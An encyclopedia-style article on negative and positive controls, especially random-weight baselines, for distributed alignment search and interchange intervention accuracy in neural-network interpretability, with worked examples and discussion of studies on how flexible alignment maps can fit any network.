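# Control models and random-model baselines in interpretability

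## How an alignment search works and why its score needs a comparison

Control models and random-model baselines are comparison runs that researchers use to check claims about what happens inside a neural network. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The final list determines the output, and researchers call the intermediate lists activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every activation and redo every multiplication, but a record of billions of multiplications is not an explanation a person can use. Interpretability research looks for descriptions people can follow. One branch of it proposes a short algorithm and tests whether parts of the network's activations behave like the algorithm's variables.

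The test yields a score between 0 and 1. In current versions, a computer searches for the match with the highest score, and a search with enough freedom will find a high-scoring match even in a network that doesn't compute the algorithm. Researchers therefore run the same search on cases where it should fail, such as a network with random weights, and on cases where it should succeed. In this literature, "alignment" means assigning the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations, and "control" means an experimental comparison. Neither term refers to an AI system's values or supervision.

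### Causal models and interchange interventions

In this setting, a causal model is a small explicit algorithm with named variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define it as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. Some variables hold the input, some hold the output, and the intermediate variables represent the hypothesis about how the network works. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism by setting the variable to a chosen value, and everything downstream is then recomputed.

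The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers correctly. A proposed causal model of the network adds the first two numbers into an intermediate sum, then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the causal model computes an intermediate sum of 4 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, it computes an intermediate sum of 9 and outputs 15. If the causal model runs on 1, 3, 5 again with its intermediate sum replaced by the 9 from the other run, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14. This is an interchange intervention, a run on one input (the base) with part of the internal state taken from a run on another input (the source). The researcher then does the same to the network, copying over the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate sum. If the network outputs 14, that is one piece of evidence that they do hold it.

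Ordinary test questions can't show which algorithm a network uses, because two correct algorithms for a task give the same output on every input. Their outputs can differ only when someone changes their intermediate variables. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example with 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 47, where nothing carries, as the source. With the carry from the source, the causal model outputs 32 instead of 42. A network that adds correctly would not output 32 on its own, so if copying part of its activations from the source produces that error, that part is a good candidate for representing the carry.

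Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{s}(b)=A_{s}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of base–source pairs, $N_s(b)$ is the network's answer on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, and $A_s(b)$ is the causal model's answer after the matching swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. When a swap uses several sources, one for each variable, $s$ stands for the whole list.

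### Distributed alignment search

We still have to choose which activations to swap. Early work tried groups of neurons, where a neuron is one entry in a layer's list of numbers. But there are too many groups to try, since even a layer of 32 neurons offers about 600 million ways to pick 16 of them. There is also no obvious reason why each concept in a network would have its own neurons. One concept may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may take part in several concepts.

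*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to get round both problems. DAS learns a rotation of the layer's activations instead of choosing neurons, so a variable can occupy any set of perpendicular directions.

1. The researcher writes down a causal model, picks a site (a layer and, in a language model, a token position), and decides how many dimensions each intermediate variable will get.
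2. A program samples base and source inputs and runs the causal model with the swap. Its output, the counterfactual output, becomes the label.
3. The program runs the network on the same inputs and multiplies the activations at the site by an orthogonal matrix $R$. Such a matrix turns the coordinate axes without stretching anything, so no information disappears.
4. In the rotated coordinates, the program overwrites the base's values with the source's, but only in the dimensions that belong to the variable.
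5. It rotates the result back and lets the network finish its computation from there.
6. It compares the network's output with the label and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent so that the label becomes more probable. The weights of the network never change, and neither does the causal model.
7. After many such updates, the researcher computes IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 replace the base activations $h_b$ with

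$$h^{*}=R^{-1}\Big(P_0\,R\,h_b+\sum_{j=1}^{k}P_j\,R\,h_{s_j}\Big)$$

where $P_j$ keeps the rotated dimensions assigned to variable $j$ and sets the rest to zero, $h_{s_j}$ are the activations on the source for that variable, and $P_0$ keeps the dimensions that belong to no variable and so stay as they were in the base.

The method has changed little since then. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses essentially the same objective and score for a language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reduces computation by training only the few columns of the matrix that define the swapped subspace. Gradient descent still doesn't choose the site, and *PLOT* (2026) points out that finding a good one can mean fitting and scoring a separate alignment at many sites. The rotation's starting point also matters, and Geiger and colleagues ran each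 search from three random seeds and reported the best result. A published IIA is therefore often the best result from several searches, each of which was itself an optimisation, so a fair comparison has to give the control the same number of searches.

### A network with two neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method on a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "p and q" from two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons and its output are

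$$H_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad H_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ,\qquad O=H_1+H_2-1.8$$

and it answers "true" when $O$ is above zero, that is, when the two neurons sum to more than 1.8. With both inputs true the sum is 1.88. The other three inputs give 1.28, 0.60 and 0, so the network is right every time.

The causal model has two intermediate variables, one equal to p and the other to q, and outputs their conjunction. An interchange intervention on the variable for p takes p from the source and q from the base, so the causal model outputs "true" when the source's p and the base's q are both true. Four possible bases and four possible sources make 16 pairs, and the right answer is "true" for four of them.

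The obvious alignment assigns p to the neuron $H_1$. Swapping that neuron makes the network add the source's $H_1$ to the base's $H_2$. The table gives this sum for every pair of base and source inputs. Each input is labeled with its values of p and q, in that order, and the sums that should exceed 1.8 are in bold.

| | base F,F | base F,T | base T,F | base T,T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| source F,F | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 |
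| source F,T | −0.34 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| source T,F | 0.94 | **1.88** | 1.28 | **2.22** |
| source T,T | 0.60 | **1.54** | 0.94 | **1.88** |

The sum in one bold cell is too low. With base (F,T) and source (T,T) it is 1.54, and the network answers "false" where the causal model outputs "true". The alignment therefore gets 15 of 16 pairs right, an IIA of 0.94, even though the network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. The error occurs because $H_1$ does not depend on p alone. A true q in the source lowers $H_1$ from 0.94 to 0.60, and the swap copies that lower value into the base run.

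Rotating the two hidden values by −20 degrees removes it. The network's first layer is itself a rotation by 20 degrees, so undoing it makes the first rotated coordinate equal $x_1$ and the second equal $x_2$. Swapping in the source's first coordinate and rotating back to the original coordinates produces the activations that the network would have had on an input with the source's p and the base's q. The network answers all such inputs correctly, so the rotated alignment gets 16 out of 16. Undoing the rotation by any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees also scores 100% on the same 16 pairs, so a perfect IIA does not single out one set of directions even here.

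A dead network, which answers "false" to every input, contains no information about p or q. It still agrees with the causal model on the 12 pairs where the right answer is "false", for an IIA of 0.75. A working network gets the same score if the swap is made where it has no effect, because the network then keeps its answer to the base input, and that answer matches the causal model on 12 of the 16 pairs. Someone who saw only the 0.75 might take it for a fairly good partial match.

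Most of these 16 pairs test very little, because the intervention changes the causal model's answer in only four of them. The rotated alignment gets all four right, the neuron alignment three, the dead network two and the useless swap none. So the gap between 0.94 and 1.00 is larger than it looks, and any score below 0.75 is worse than finding no structure at all. This floor also depends on the causal model, because interventions change the answer at different rates in different models. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports a floor of about 0.50 for two causal models of one task and about 0.60 for two others.

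### The hierarchical equality task

Many of the experiments on controls use a slightly larger problem, hierarchical equality, which psychologists devised to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is the truth value of

$$(w=x)=(y=z)$$

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. So AABB and ABCD are true, while ABCC and BBCD are false. The natural causal model has two intermediate variables, which are whether w equals x and whether y equals z. If BBCD is the base and ABCC is the source, replacing the base's left-pair value with the source's changes it from "match" to "no match". The right pair in the base doesn't match either, so the two values now agree and the output changes from "false" to "true".

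Geiger and colleagues represented each object as a random vector and trained a three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly. They trained the rotation on 640,000 examples with equal numbers of "true" and "false" labels, so always giving the same answer would score 0.50. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the natural causal model, while a search through groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. In the third layer, DAS scored 0.50, the same as a constant answer.

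These figures are the best of three seeds, and they come from the training pairs, although Geiger and colleagues had also made 19,200 test pairs. Scoring on the training pairs probably made no practical difference, because a 16-by-16 matrix could memorise little from hundreds of thousands of examples. It would matter more in a large model with a few thousand examples.

### Finding structure and making it

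A constant answer sets a minimum score that can be calculated in advance, but it is harder to say how far above that minimum the search alone can raise the score. The search chooses one angle in the two-neuron network and 120 in a layer of 16 neurons. Wu and colleagues applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose activations at each token are a list of 4,096 numbers. The rotation for a single layer is then a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with 16.8 million trained parameters. Because the matrix must be a rotation, only about half of these, or more than eight million, are free to vary.

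Gradient descent adjusts all of these to raise agreement with the causal model. If the network computes the variable, this freedom helps the search locate it. If it doesn't, the search will still use any direction that happens to push the output the right way when overwritten. It then creates structure out of activations that the network was using for other things or not using at all. The IIA alone therefore can't show whether the network computes the variable.

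*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. A language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are") has a direction in its activations that steers the choice between "is" and "are". It may well have another direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and has no effect on the verb. An absurd causal model could have masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A search can satisfy this causal model by swapping activations along a diagonal between the two directions.

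For example, suppose the gender coordinate is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and both sentences have the same verb-number coordinate. Source and base then differ by 2 in gender and by 0 in number. The part of this difference that lies along the 45-degree diagonal has length √2, and adding it to the base moves the base by 1 in gender and by 1 in number. Information about gender has now changed the number coordinate, where the model never stores it, and if the change is large enough, the verb changes too. With a pure rotation and two perpendicular directions, at most half of the gender difference can be transferred to the number coordinate. A map that can also stretch the axes has no such limit, which fits Sutter and colleagues' finding that parasites can also occur under rotations, but only under stricter conditions.

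Their experiments allowed a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1B, this produced strong effects for the absurd gender rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, it aligned the carry in two-digit addition, where rotations alone had failed. The carry is the more worrying case because a researcher might seriously propose it. To test whether the model relied on the two-dimensional plane that the search had found, Sutter and colleagues deleted it. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average over ten trials. That is a very small loss for a variable that is supposed to set the tens digit, since 45 of the 100 combinations of ones digits carry. The researchers concede that this doesn't prove the model ignores the plane, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing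 part.

What counts as a parasite is open to dispute, because the definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model's normal operation. Sutter and colleagues give only sufficient conditions for that, not a general test. This hardly matters for the gender rule, since nobody thinks a competent model of English works that way. Whether the carry counts as a parasite depends more on the geometry. When Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on genuine subject-verb agreement, each input already lay in the region of the plane that produces its own output. In the two parasitic cases, all the inputs lay in a region where the output did not change, and the direction that distinguished them was perpendicular to the one that moved the output.

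Testing on new pairs exposes a rotation that has memorised its training examples, but it does not solve this problem, because the gender direction and the verb direction are both real and work as well on new sentences as on old ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) evaluated its interventions on held-out data and found the effects there. The paper also records an existing concern that these methods may introduce new information instead of reflecting what the network does, and it proves that with no limit on the alignment map, almost any network can match any algorithm.

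### Negative and positive controls

The remedy is a standard experimental tool, the negative control, which is a run of the whole method on a case where the structure is absent, or where there is strong reason to presume so. A DAS score of 0.95 on the network of interest is substantial evidence if the control scores 0.55, but almost none if the control scores 0.93. The comparison works only if the control receives the full procedure, with a new rotation trained from scratch on the same number of examples. Applying the finished rotation to another network would show only that the rotation does not transfer, which is already expected.

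A negative control depends on an argument that the search should find nothing, and some of these arguments are stronger than others. In the Alpaca experiment, the model had to judge whether an amount of money lay between two bounds. Wu and colleagues also trained DAS on the token just before the first digit of the amount, where "nothing should be expected to be aligned". The model reads from left to right, so it cannot have used the amount by that token. This is as close to a guarantee as the field gets, but it covers only variables that depend on the amount. The model could already have computed a variable that depends only on the bounds, because they come earlier in the prompt. The gender rule is a weaker negative control because it rests on a judgement about what a competent model would do. Another common choice is an untrained network, which Geiger and colleagues included in the paper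 that introduced DAS.

A positive control is a run on a case where the structure is known to be present. It guards against false negatives, which negative controls can't catch because a method that scores low on everything passes them all. A low IIA on a real network can mean that the variable is absent, or that the search missed it because of an unlucky seed or too small a subspace. Wu and colleagues make this point about large models, where a failure to find an alignment "could easily be a failure of the alignment search algorithm".

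Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* provides most of a positive control for hierarchical equality by setting a network's weights by hand. The network's first layer has eight neurons. Four hold the positive and negative parts of the difference between w and x, so they are all zero exactly when the two objects match, and the other four do the same for y and z. Assigning the two variables to these two groups gives an IIA of 1.00 on 2,048 interchange examples. This confirms that the swapping and scoring work, but it doesn't test the search, because the alignment came from the network's design and not from gradient descent. A fuller test would hide the two groups with a rotation, as in the two-neuron network, and check that DAS recovers them from a random start.

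## Running the search on untrained and scrambled networks

A network with random weights is a convenient negative control because it has not been trained and so cannot have learned the causal model. The search's score on such a network is the random-model baseline.

To run this control, the researcher changes only the network's weights and keeps the architecture, base–source pairs, causal model, site, kind of alignment map and training budget the same. The researcher then repeats the search from scratch on the randomised network, with the same number of seeds and layers to choose from as on the original. A single randomised network is a weak baseline because another draw of random weights might score higher or lower. With many draws, the researcher can compute a p-value.

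### The first test with DAS

Geiger and colleagues ran this control on the hierarchical equality task in 2023. They trained rotations on frozen random networks that had 50% accuracy on the ordinary questions. Each of the four objects was a vector of 4 numbers, so every network had a 16-dimensional input. Only the width of the hidden layers changed, and the researchers expected wider layers to contain more random structure that the search could exploit.

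IIA stayed at chance in the small networks (0.50 if the labels were balanced as in the paper's other runs) and rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. The paper shows the scores only as a curve, but a later blog post, *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, reports an IIA of 0.64 for a hidden layer 256 times as wide as the input, which would be 4,096 neurons.

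Geiger and colleagues concluded that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure", but they wrote in the caption to the curve that an oversized hidden layer "allows DAS to manipulate the model behavior". The two statements are compatible only if the first depends heavily on the word "entirely". At 0.64, the search gets 14 more swaps in every 100 right than a constant answer would, in a network that has learned nothing. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a rotation can't find hierarchical equality in small random layers. That is enough to defend the paper's main result, an IIA of 1.00 in a trained layer of 16 neurons.

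Middling scores are harder to interpret in wide layers. In the second layer of a trained network with 32 neurons per layer, DAS scored between 0.63 and 0.67 for the same causal model. At this width, the random baseline makes it reasonable to guess that the layer represents the two equalities weakly or partially. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the width of Alpaca's layers, the same score could come from the search alone.

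Width may help because each neuron in a random layer computes a slightly different nonlinear function of the 16 input numbers. A weighted sum of thousands of these functions can come fairly close to testing whether w equals x, but a handful can't be combined into a usable test. So a wide random layer probably has a direction that tracks the variable, although nothing in the network uses it. It also has directions that move the output, because the output depends on the layer through the random weights above it. A swap along a diagonal between the two kinds of direction can then carry information from one to the other, as in the example of masculine and feminine subjects. This explanation fits the curve Geiger and colleagues found, but they didn't test it.

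Memorisation may also contribute to the rise, because a rotation of 4,096 dimensions has far more free parameters than the main experiments had training pairs. If the random-network scores were measured on training pairs, as the main scores were, some of the rise may disappear on new pairs.

The input stayed at 16 dimensions throughout, so the experiment also doesn't separate the effect of absolute width from that of the ratio of width to input. This makes it hard to predict the result for a language model. Each layer of a language model is only as wide as the vector for a single token, which suggests a low ratio. But the prompts for a given task may differ in only two or three quantities, such as an amount of money and two bounds, in which case the relevant ratio could be very high. These results are for rotations, and non-linear maps can raise the scores of random networks much further.

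The 2023 paper's other experiment had no random control. It applied DAS to BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. BERT's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as in "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". Some pairs contain a negation, which reverses the answer. The causal model has one variable for the relation between the two words and one for whether a negation is present. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9.

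*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* repeated this experiment, with a best IIA of 0.952 over three seeds, and then ran the search on a BERT with entirely random weights. The random network scored 0.360, 0.385 and 0.393 with swapped subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. The post counts this as a clean pass. The result is useful evidence, but it comes from a personal blog without peer review. BERT's layers are also no wider than its token vectors, so the test may not have reached the range where the 2023 curve began to rise. The scores are oddly low, since a network that always gives the same answer should score 0.50 on balanced labels, so something other than missing structure must be affecting them.

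### Which weights to randomise

*Random network* can mean several things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several ways to scramble a network and notes that they test different things. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon.

Full reinitialisation replaces every weight with a random one, which tests whether the architecture and the data can produce the score without any learning. The researcher still has to choose how large the random weights should be. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared two options while testing a different interpretability method on the Pythia language models. The first was the published copy of each model from before its first training step. The second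 redrew each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. On several measures, the redrawn models resembled the trained ones more closely than the copies from before training did. The researchers suspect this is due to the size of the weights, which training can change a great deal and which affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

Scale could also matter for DAS. A rotation can't stretch anything, so it can't compensate for activations that are too small to affect the output. An untrained network might therefore score low because its weights are small. Matching their variance to that of the trained network's weights rules out this explanation.

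A researcher can also keep the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and randomise everything after them. This tests whether the information was already in the embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example that uses a linear readout instead of DAS. The readout predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. It explained about 45% of the variance using the embeddings alone, and still about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. Compared only with random guessing, these results would seem to come from computation in the layers.

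The BERT result is a natural candidate for this control because embeddings provide word identity. Geiger and colleagues found that they could split the apparent representation of the relation between the two words almost perfectly into two representations of the words themselves, with an IIA of up to 0.98. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* ran this control and got 0.336 with trained embeddings and 0.339 with random ones. Word identity alone therefore didn't raise the score, though the random layers may have failed to carry it to the output.

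Randomising a single block of layers shows whether the score depends on that block. Blocks below the site produce the representation, so if randomising one of them lowers the score, the information came through that block. Blocks above the site read the representation, so a drop there means the output depended on how that block reads the information. The blog post randomised layers cumulatively, starting with the classifier, the final part that turns activations into an answer, and working down. The table gives most of its results. F1 measures how well the network does the ordinary task, and a perfect score is 1.

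| Randomised parts of BERT | Task F1 | IIA at layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| classifier and layers 8–11 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| everything except embeddings | 0.333 | 0.336 |
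| everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The post describes the decline as monotonic, which is not quite right. The three seeds on the intact network differed by 0.08, so small differences between rows mean little. The broad pattern still shows that DAS responds to the weights at and above the site.

In the second row, the classifier is random and the network makes many mistakes on the ordinary task, yet IIA hardly changes. The post infers that the causal structure is in the representations and not in the readout. But Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA is just ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are the same input, because such a swap changes nothing. On those pairs, this network can do no better than it does on the task. To reach 0.947 overall, the search must have found swaps that correct the network's mistakes. (The two columns come from different examples and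 perhaps different measures, but the gap is large.) The post is therefore very likely right that layer 9 holds the relevant information, but an IIA of 0.947 is a poor description of how this network arrives at its answers.

A random orthogonal transformation scrambles a layer without losing anything. The researcher multiplies the activations $h$ at the site by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which keeps all distances and angles. If a compensating $Q^{-1}$ follows before the next layer, the control is useless for DAS, because the search can replace its rotation $R$ with $R'=RQ^{-1}$. For any projection $P$ onto the swapped dimensions,

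$$Q^{-1}R'^{-1}P\,R'\,Qh = R^{-1}P\,Rh,$$

so every swap has the same effect as before. A method that looks for variables in individual neurons would notice the change, but DAS can't. The transformation has to stay in place, so that the later layers receive the same information along directions they never learned to read. A high IIA would then mean that the search can steer the output without the normal connection between the representation and its readers. This control changes the network and retrains the map, whereas a random rotation of the map leaves the network alone.

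Early training checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, show whether the alignment appears together with the ability. If IIA is already high while the network still performs at chance, the network can't be using the variable to solve the task. Checkpoints are realistic controls because a partly trained language model already has sensible activations and may produce the right kind of answer to a prompt. But they give a weaker guarantee that the structure is absent, since the network may have learned part of it by then.

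Heap and colleagues also tried a control that keeps the network's weights but replaces each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurs. The network then receives no information about the text except its length. If a DAS experiment with this control scored higher than a constant answer, that would point to memorised training pairs or a programming error.

### Low scores for the wrong reason

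A random network can fail the test for reasons unrelated to its representations. Suppose that an untrained network's score for "true" is higher than its score for "false" by between 0.02 and 0.03 on every input, so it always answers "true". A swap that shifts this difference by 0.005 in the right direction changes no answers, and IIA stays at 0.50 on balanced labels. The hidden layer may still contain all the information in the input, since a wide random layer loses very little. A researcher would find the low baseline reassuring and conclude that the search had found nothing, when it had found a swap whose effect was too small to change any answers.

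This seems to have happened in at least part of the BERT experiment. If a test set is split evenly between two labels, a network that always gives the same answer has an F1 of 0.667 for that label and 0 for the other. The average is 0.333, which is exactly the task score in every row of the table after the first two. The networks in those rows almost certainly gave the same answer to every ordinary question.

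The post's IIA is harder to interpret. It might be the share of matching answers, as *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* defines it. In that case the labels for the swaps were probably uneven, because with even labels a constant answer would score 0.50, not 0.34. If about a third of the labels were of one kind, a network that always gave that answer would score about 0.33, and one that always gave the other would score about 0.67. The scores for layers 10 and 11, 0.68 and 0.70, are close to that and would then reflect no structure. The post may instead have computed IIA as an F1 score too. Then 0.33 is the floor, and 0.68 and 0.70 mean that the search changed the answers of a network that otherwise always gives the same one. That would be a worrying degree of control over a network that can't do the task. I don't think the published numbers are enough to tell which reading is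 right, but a count of how often each answer occurred after the swaps would be.

Counting the answers is the simplest safeguard. A researcher can also measure how far, and in which direction, each swap moves the difference between the two scores, rather than only checking whether the answer flips. The threshold between the answers can also be shifted until the random network gives each one half the time. The learning rate matters too, because a rate that suits a trained network may leave the search stuck on a random one. Heap and colleagues had a similar problem with a score that compares a model's prediction error before and after its activations are replaced. They concluded that the score only makes sense for the trained model, because a random model predicts text very badly either way.

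In language models, the baseline also depends on which answers count. On a task with the answers "Yes" and "No" and balanced labels, a random model gets about 0.50 if the score only compares those two tokens. If the model has to rank the right token above all the others in a 50,000-token vocabulary, a random model will usually produce an irrelevant token and score close to zero. A trained model that always says "Yes" gets 0.50 under both rules, so under the second it beats the random model by almost 0.50, although it has only learned what an answer looks like. Scoring over the two candidates is therefore the fairer comparison, and the share of answers that fall outside them is worth reporting separately.

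### Controls that behave like the trained network

A random network differs from a trained one in almost every respect, and better scoring can't change that. A closer control would be a network that gives confident, varied answers but was trained on a task where computing the causal model's variables doesn't help.

One way to get such a network is to train the same architecture on the same inputs with a different rule. For hierarchical equality, the network could learn to output only whether w equals x. Suppose pairs match half the time and the search finds this network's one real variable. After a swap of the left-pair value, the network outputs the source's value, while the causal model outputs whether that value equals the base's right-pair value. These outputs agree only when the base's right pair matches, which is half the time. Swapping the right-pair value gives no higher accuracy,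 so the expected IIA is 0.50. Any excess over 0.50 measures how much the search can raise IIA in a network with normal weights and a working output.

Another option is to assign random labels to a fixed set of inputs and train the network until it reproduces them all. These labels follow no rule, so there is a strong argument that the network doesn't contain the causal model. It matches the trained network's confidence but not its answers, since it gets only about half of the real answers right. To match the answers too, the researcher could train the network to memorise the correct labels for a small set of inputs, then check on new inputs that it hasn't learned the general rule.

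The more closely a control network's behaviour matches the trained model's, the weaker the case that the control lacks the structure. A network that solves the whole task may compute the answer through the very variables in question. This is possible even if its layers are random. Heap and colleagues cite work by Zhong and Andreas (2024), who trained only the embeddings of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and left all other weights random. The networks still learned surprising algorithmic abilities. Such a network would be an attractive control for DAS because it has random layers and a meaningful output, but a high IIA on it could mean either that the search created the variable or that the embeddings learned to make the random layers compute it.

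Neither of the DAS studies described here used a behaviour-matched network. Geiger and colleagues used untrained networks, and *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* scrambled a trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends controls that preserve the task, but its experiments compare linear readouts on trained and randomised models. Other groups may have run task-preserving controls with DAS. Training a control for a small task should take little computing time, since each training phase in Geiger and colleagues' study took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card. Most researchers cannot retrain a large language model from scratch, so fine-tuning a copy on a different rule for the same prompts is more practical.

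## How a flexible alignment map fits any network

Random networks scored low in Geiger and colleagues' experiments partly because the alignment map was a rotation. The same swaps work with any invertible function, and more flexible functions are worth trying because a network might store a variable along a curve or in some other shape that no rotation can isolate.

Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm. They also trained flexible maps by gradient descent, and on some networks with random weights these maps reached an IIA of 100%.

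### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 1 concerns a network and a causal model that give the same answers to ordinary inputs. If five assumptions hold, every layer has an invertible alignment map under which each interchange intervention on the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. IIA is then exactly 1, whatever the intermediate variables are. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and of images with a fixed resolution, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
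2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if the activations are exact numbers and not rounded as in a computer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give it. A language model with a large vocabulary could break this rule for a few tokens, but that seems to be rare in practice.
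4. The order of the variables fits the order of the layers. The network must be deep enough to place each variable after the ones it depends on, and wide enough to give each variable its own coordinate and leave one coordinate free in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The paper's phrase "any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm that solves the task. The theorem doesn't cover the absurd rule that ties verbs to gender, because the rule's answers differ from the language model's even without any swaps. Strictly speaking, it also doesn't cover the hierarchical equality network, because that network's inputs are real-valued vectors.

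### How to build the map

The proof constructs the map explicitly. For example, the two-neuron network for "p and q" has four inputs, numbered 1 (F,F), 2 (F,T), 3 (T,F) and 4 (T,T). The alignment map sends the activations for input 1 to the point (1, 1), those for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on, so either coordinate alone identifies the input. The first coordinate is assigned to the variable for p, and the second is left free.

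A swap with source 4 and base 2 then produces the point (4, 2). No input leads to this point, so the inverse of the map can send it to any pair of neuron values that isn't already taken. The source's p and the base's q are both true, so the network should output "true", which it does whenever its two neurons sum to more than 1.8. The inverse can therefore send (4, 2) to (1, 1). With source 2 and base 4, p is false, so (2, 4) can go to (0.5, 0.5), where the network outputs "false". The other ten points with two different coordinates get destinations in the same way. An unused destination is always available, because all neuron values close enough to a pair that gives the right output also give that output.

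All 16 swaps now give the correct output, but the inverse map is a lookup table. Whoever built it worked out the causal model's answers and stored a pair of neuron values that produces each one. The network contributes only the last step, comparing a sum with 1.8.

A different causal model just needs different entries. For example, a second model could have "p equals q" as its intermediate variable and "p and (p equals q)" as its output. It gives the same ordinary answers as the first model. With source (F,F) and base (T,F), however, it takes "equal" from the source and a true p from the base, so it outputs "true", while the first model takes a false p from the source and outputs "false". Changing the destination of the point (1, 3), along with any other entries where the two models disagree, gives the second model a perfect score on the same network. A rotation doesn't have this freedom,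 because placing a few activations determines where all the others go.

For deeper networks, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer. Since no layer maps different activations to the same output, the map at the next layer can still recover which inputs and swaps came before.

The fifth assumption is needed for the four points where source and base are the same. At these points the inverse must return the network's real activations, so the network gives its ordinary answer, and no choice of map can correct that answer if it is wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't cover untrained networks, and Sutter and colleagues' results on them are purely experimental. The construction does suggest why those results were possible. Swaps between two different inputs still lead to unoccupied points, so a map that gets all of these swaps right should also exist for an untrained network that meets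 the other assumptions.

Even for trained networks, the theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Gradient descent may not find it, and a lookup table is useless for inputs that aren't in it. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting. Experiments are needed to determine how well a trained map can fit a network in practice.

### Three kinds of map on hierarchical equality

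Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map, each of which makes a different assumption about how networks store information.

The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so a variable has to occupy a group of neurons. The search adds one neuron at a time to each group, always choosing those that reduce the error most. An orthogonal map is the rotation of ordinary DAS. (Sutter and colleagues call it linear, although general linear maps can also stretch the axes.)

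The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, a neural network designed to have an exact inverse. In the standard design, each of its layers splits the list of activations into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$a'=a+F(b),\qquad b'=b+G(a').$$

$F$ and $G$ are small neural networks that don't need to be invertible, because one can undo the layer by computing $b=b'-G(a')$ and then $a=a'-F(b)$. Adding layers or widening $F$ and $G$ makes the map more flexible.

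The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which solved more than 99% of ordinary questions. For each map, Sutter and colleagues trained on 1,280,000 interventions, tested on 10,000 new ones and took the best of ten seeds. The identity map generally did worst. The orthogonal map did well in the first two layers but much worse in the third, as in Geiger and colleagues' original study. A ten-layer non-linear map reached nearly perfect IIA in every layer of the network, whether the causal model included both equalities or only the left one.

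The drop had suggested that the network computes the two equalities early and has merged them into an answer by the third layer. With the non-linear map, every layer looks equally good, so the score no longer helps to locate the variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related general point that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

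Sutter and colleagues then applied the maps to the first layer of the network at different stages of training, giving each equality eight coordinates. On the untrained network, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80%, whereas rotations had stayed at chance on small random layers in the 2023 experiment. Simpler maps caught up gradually as the network learned the task.

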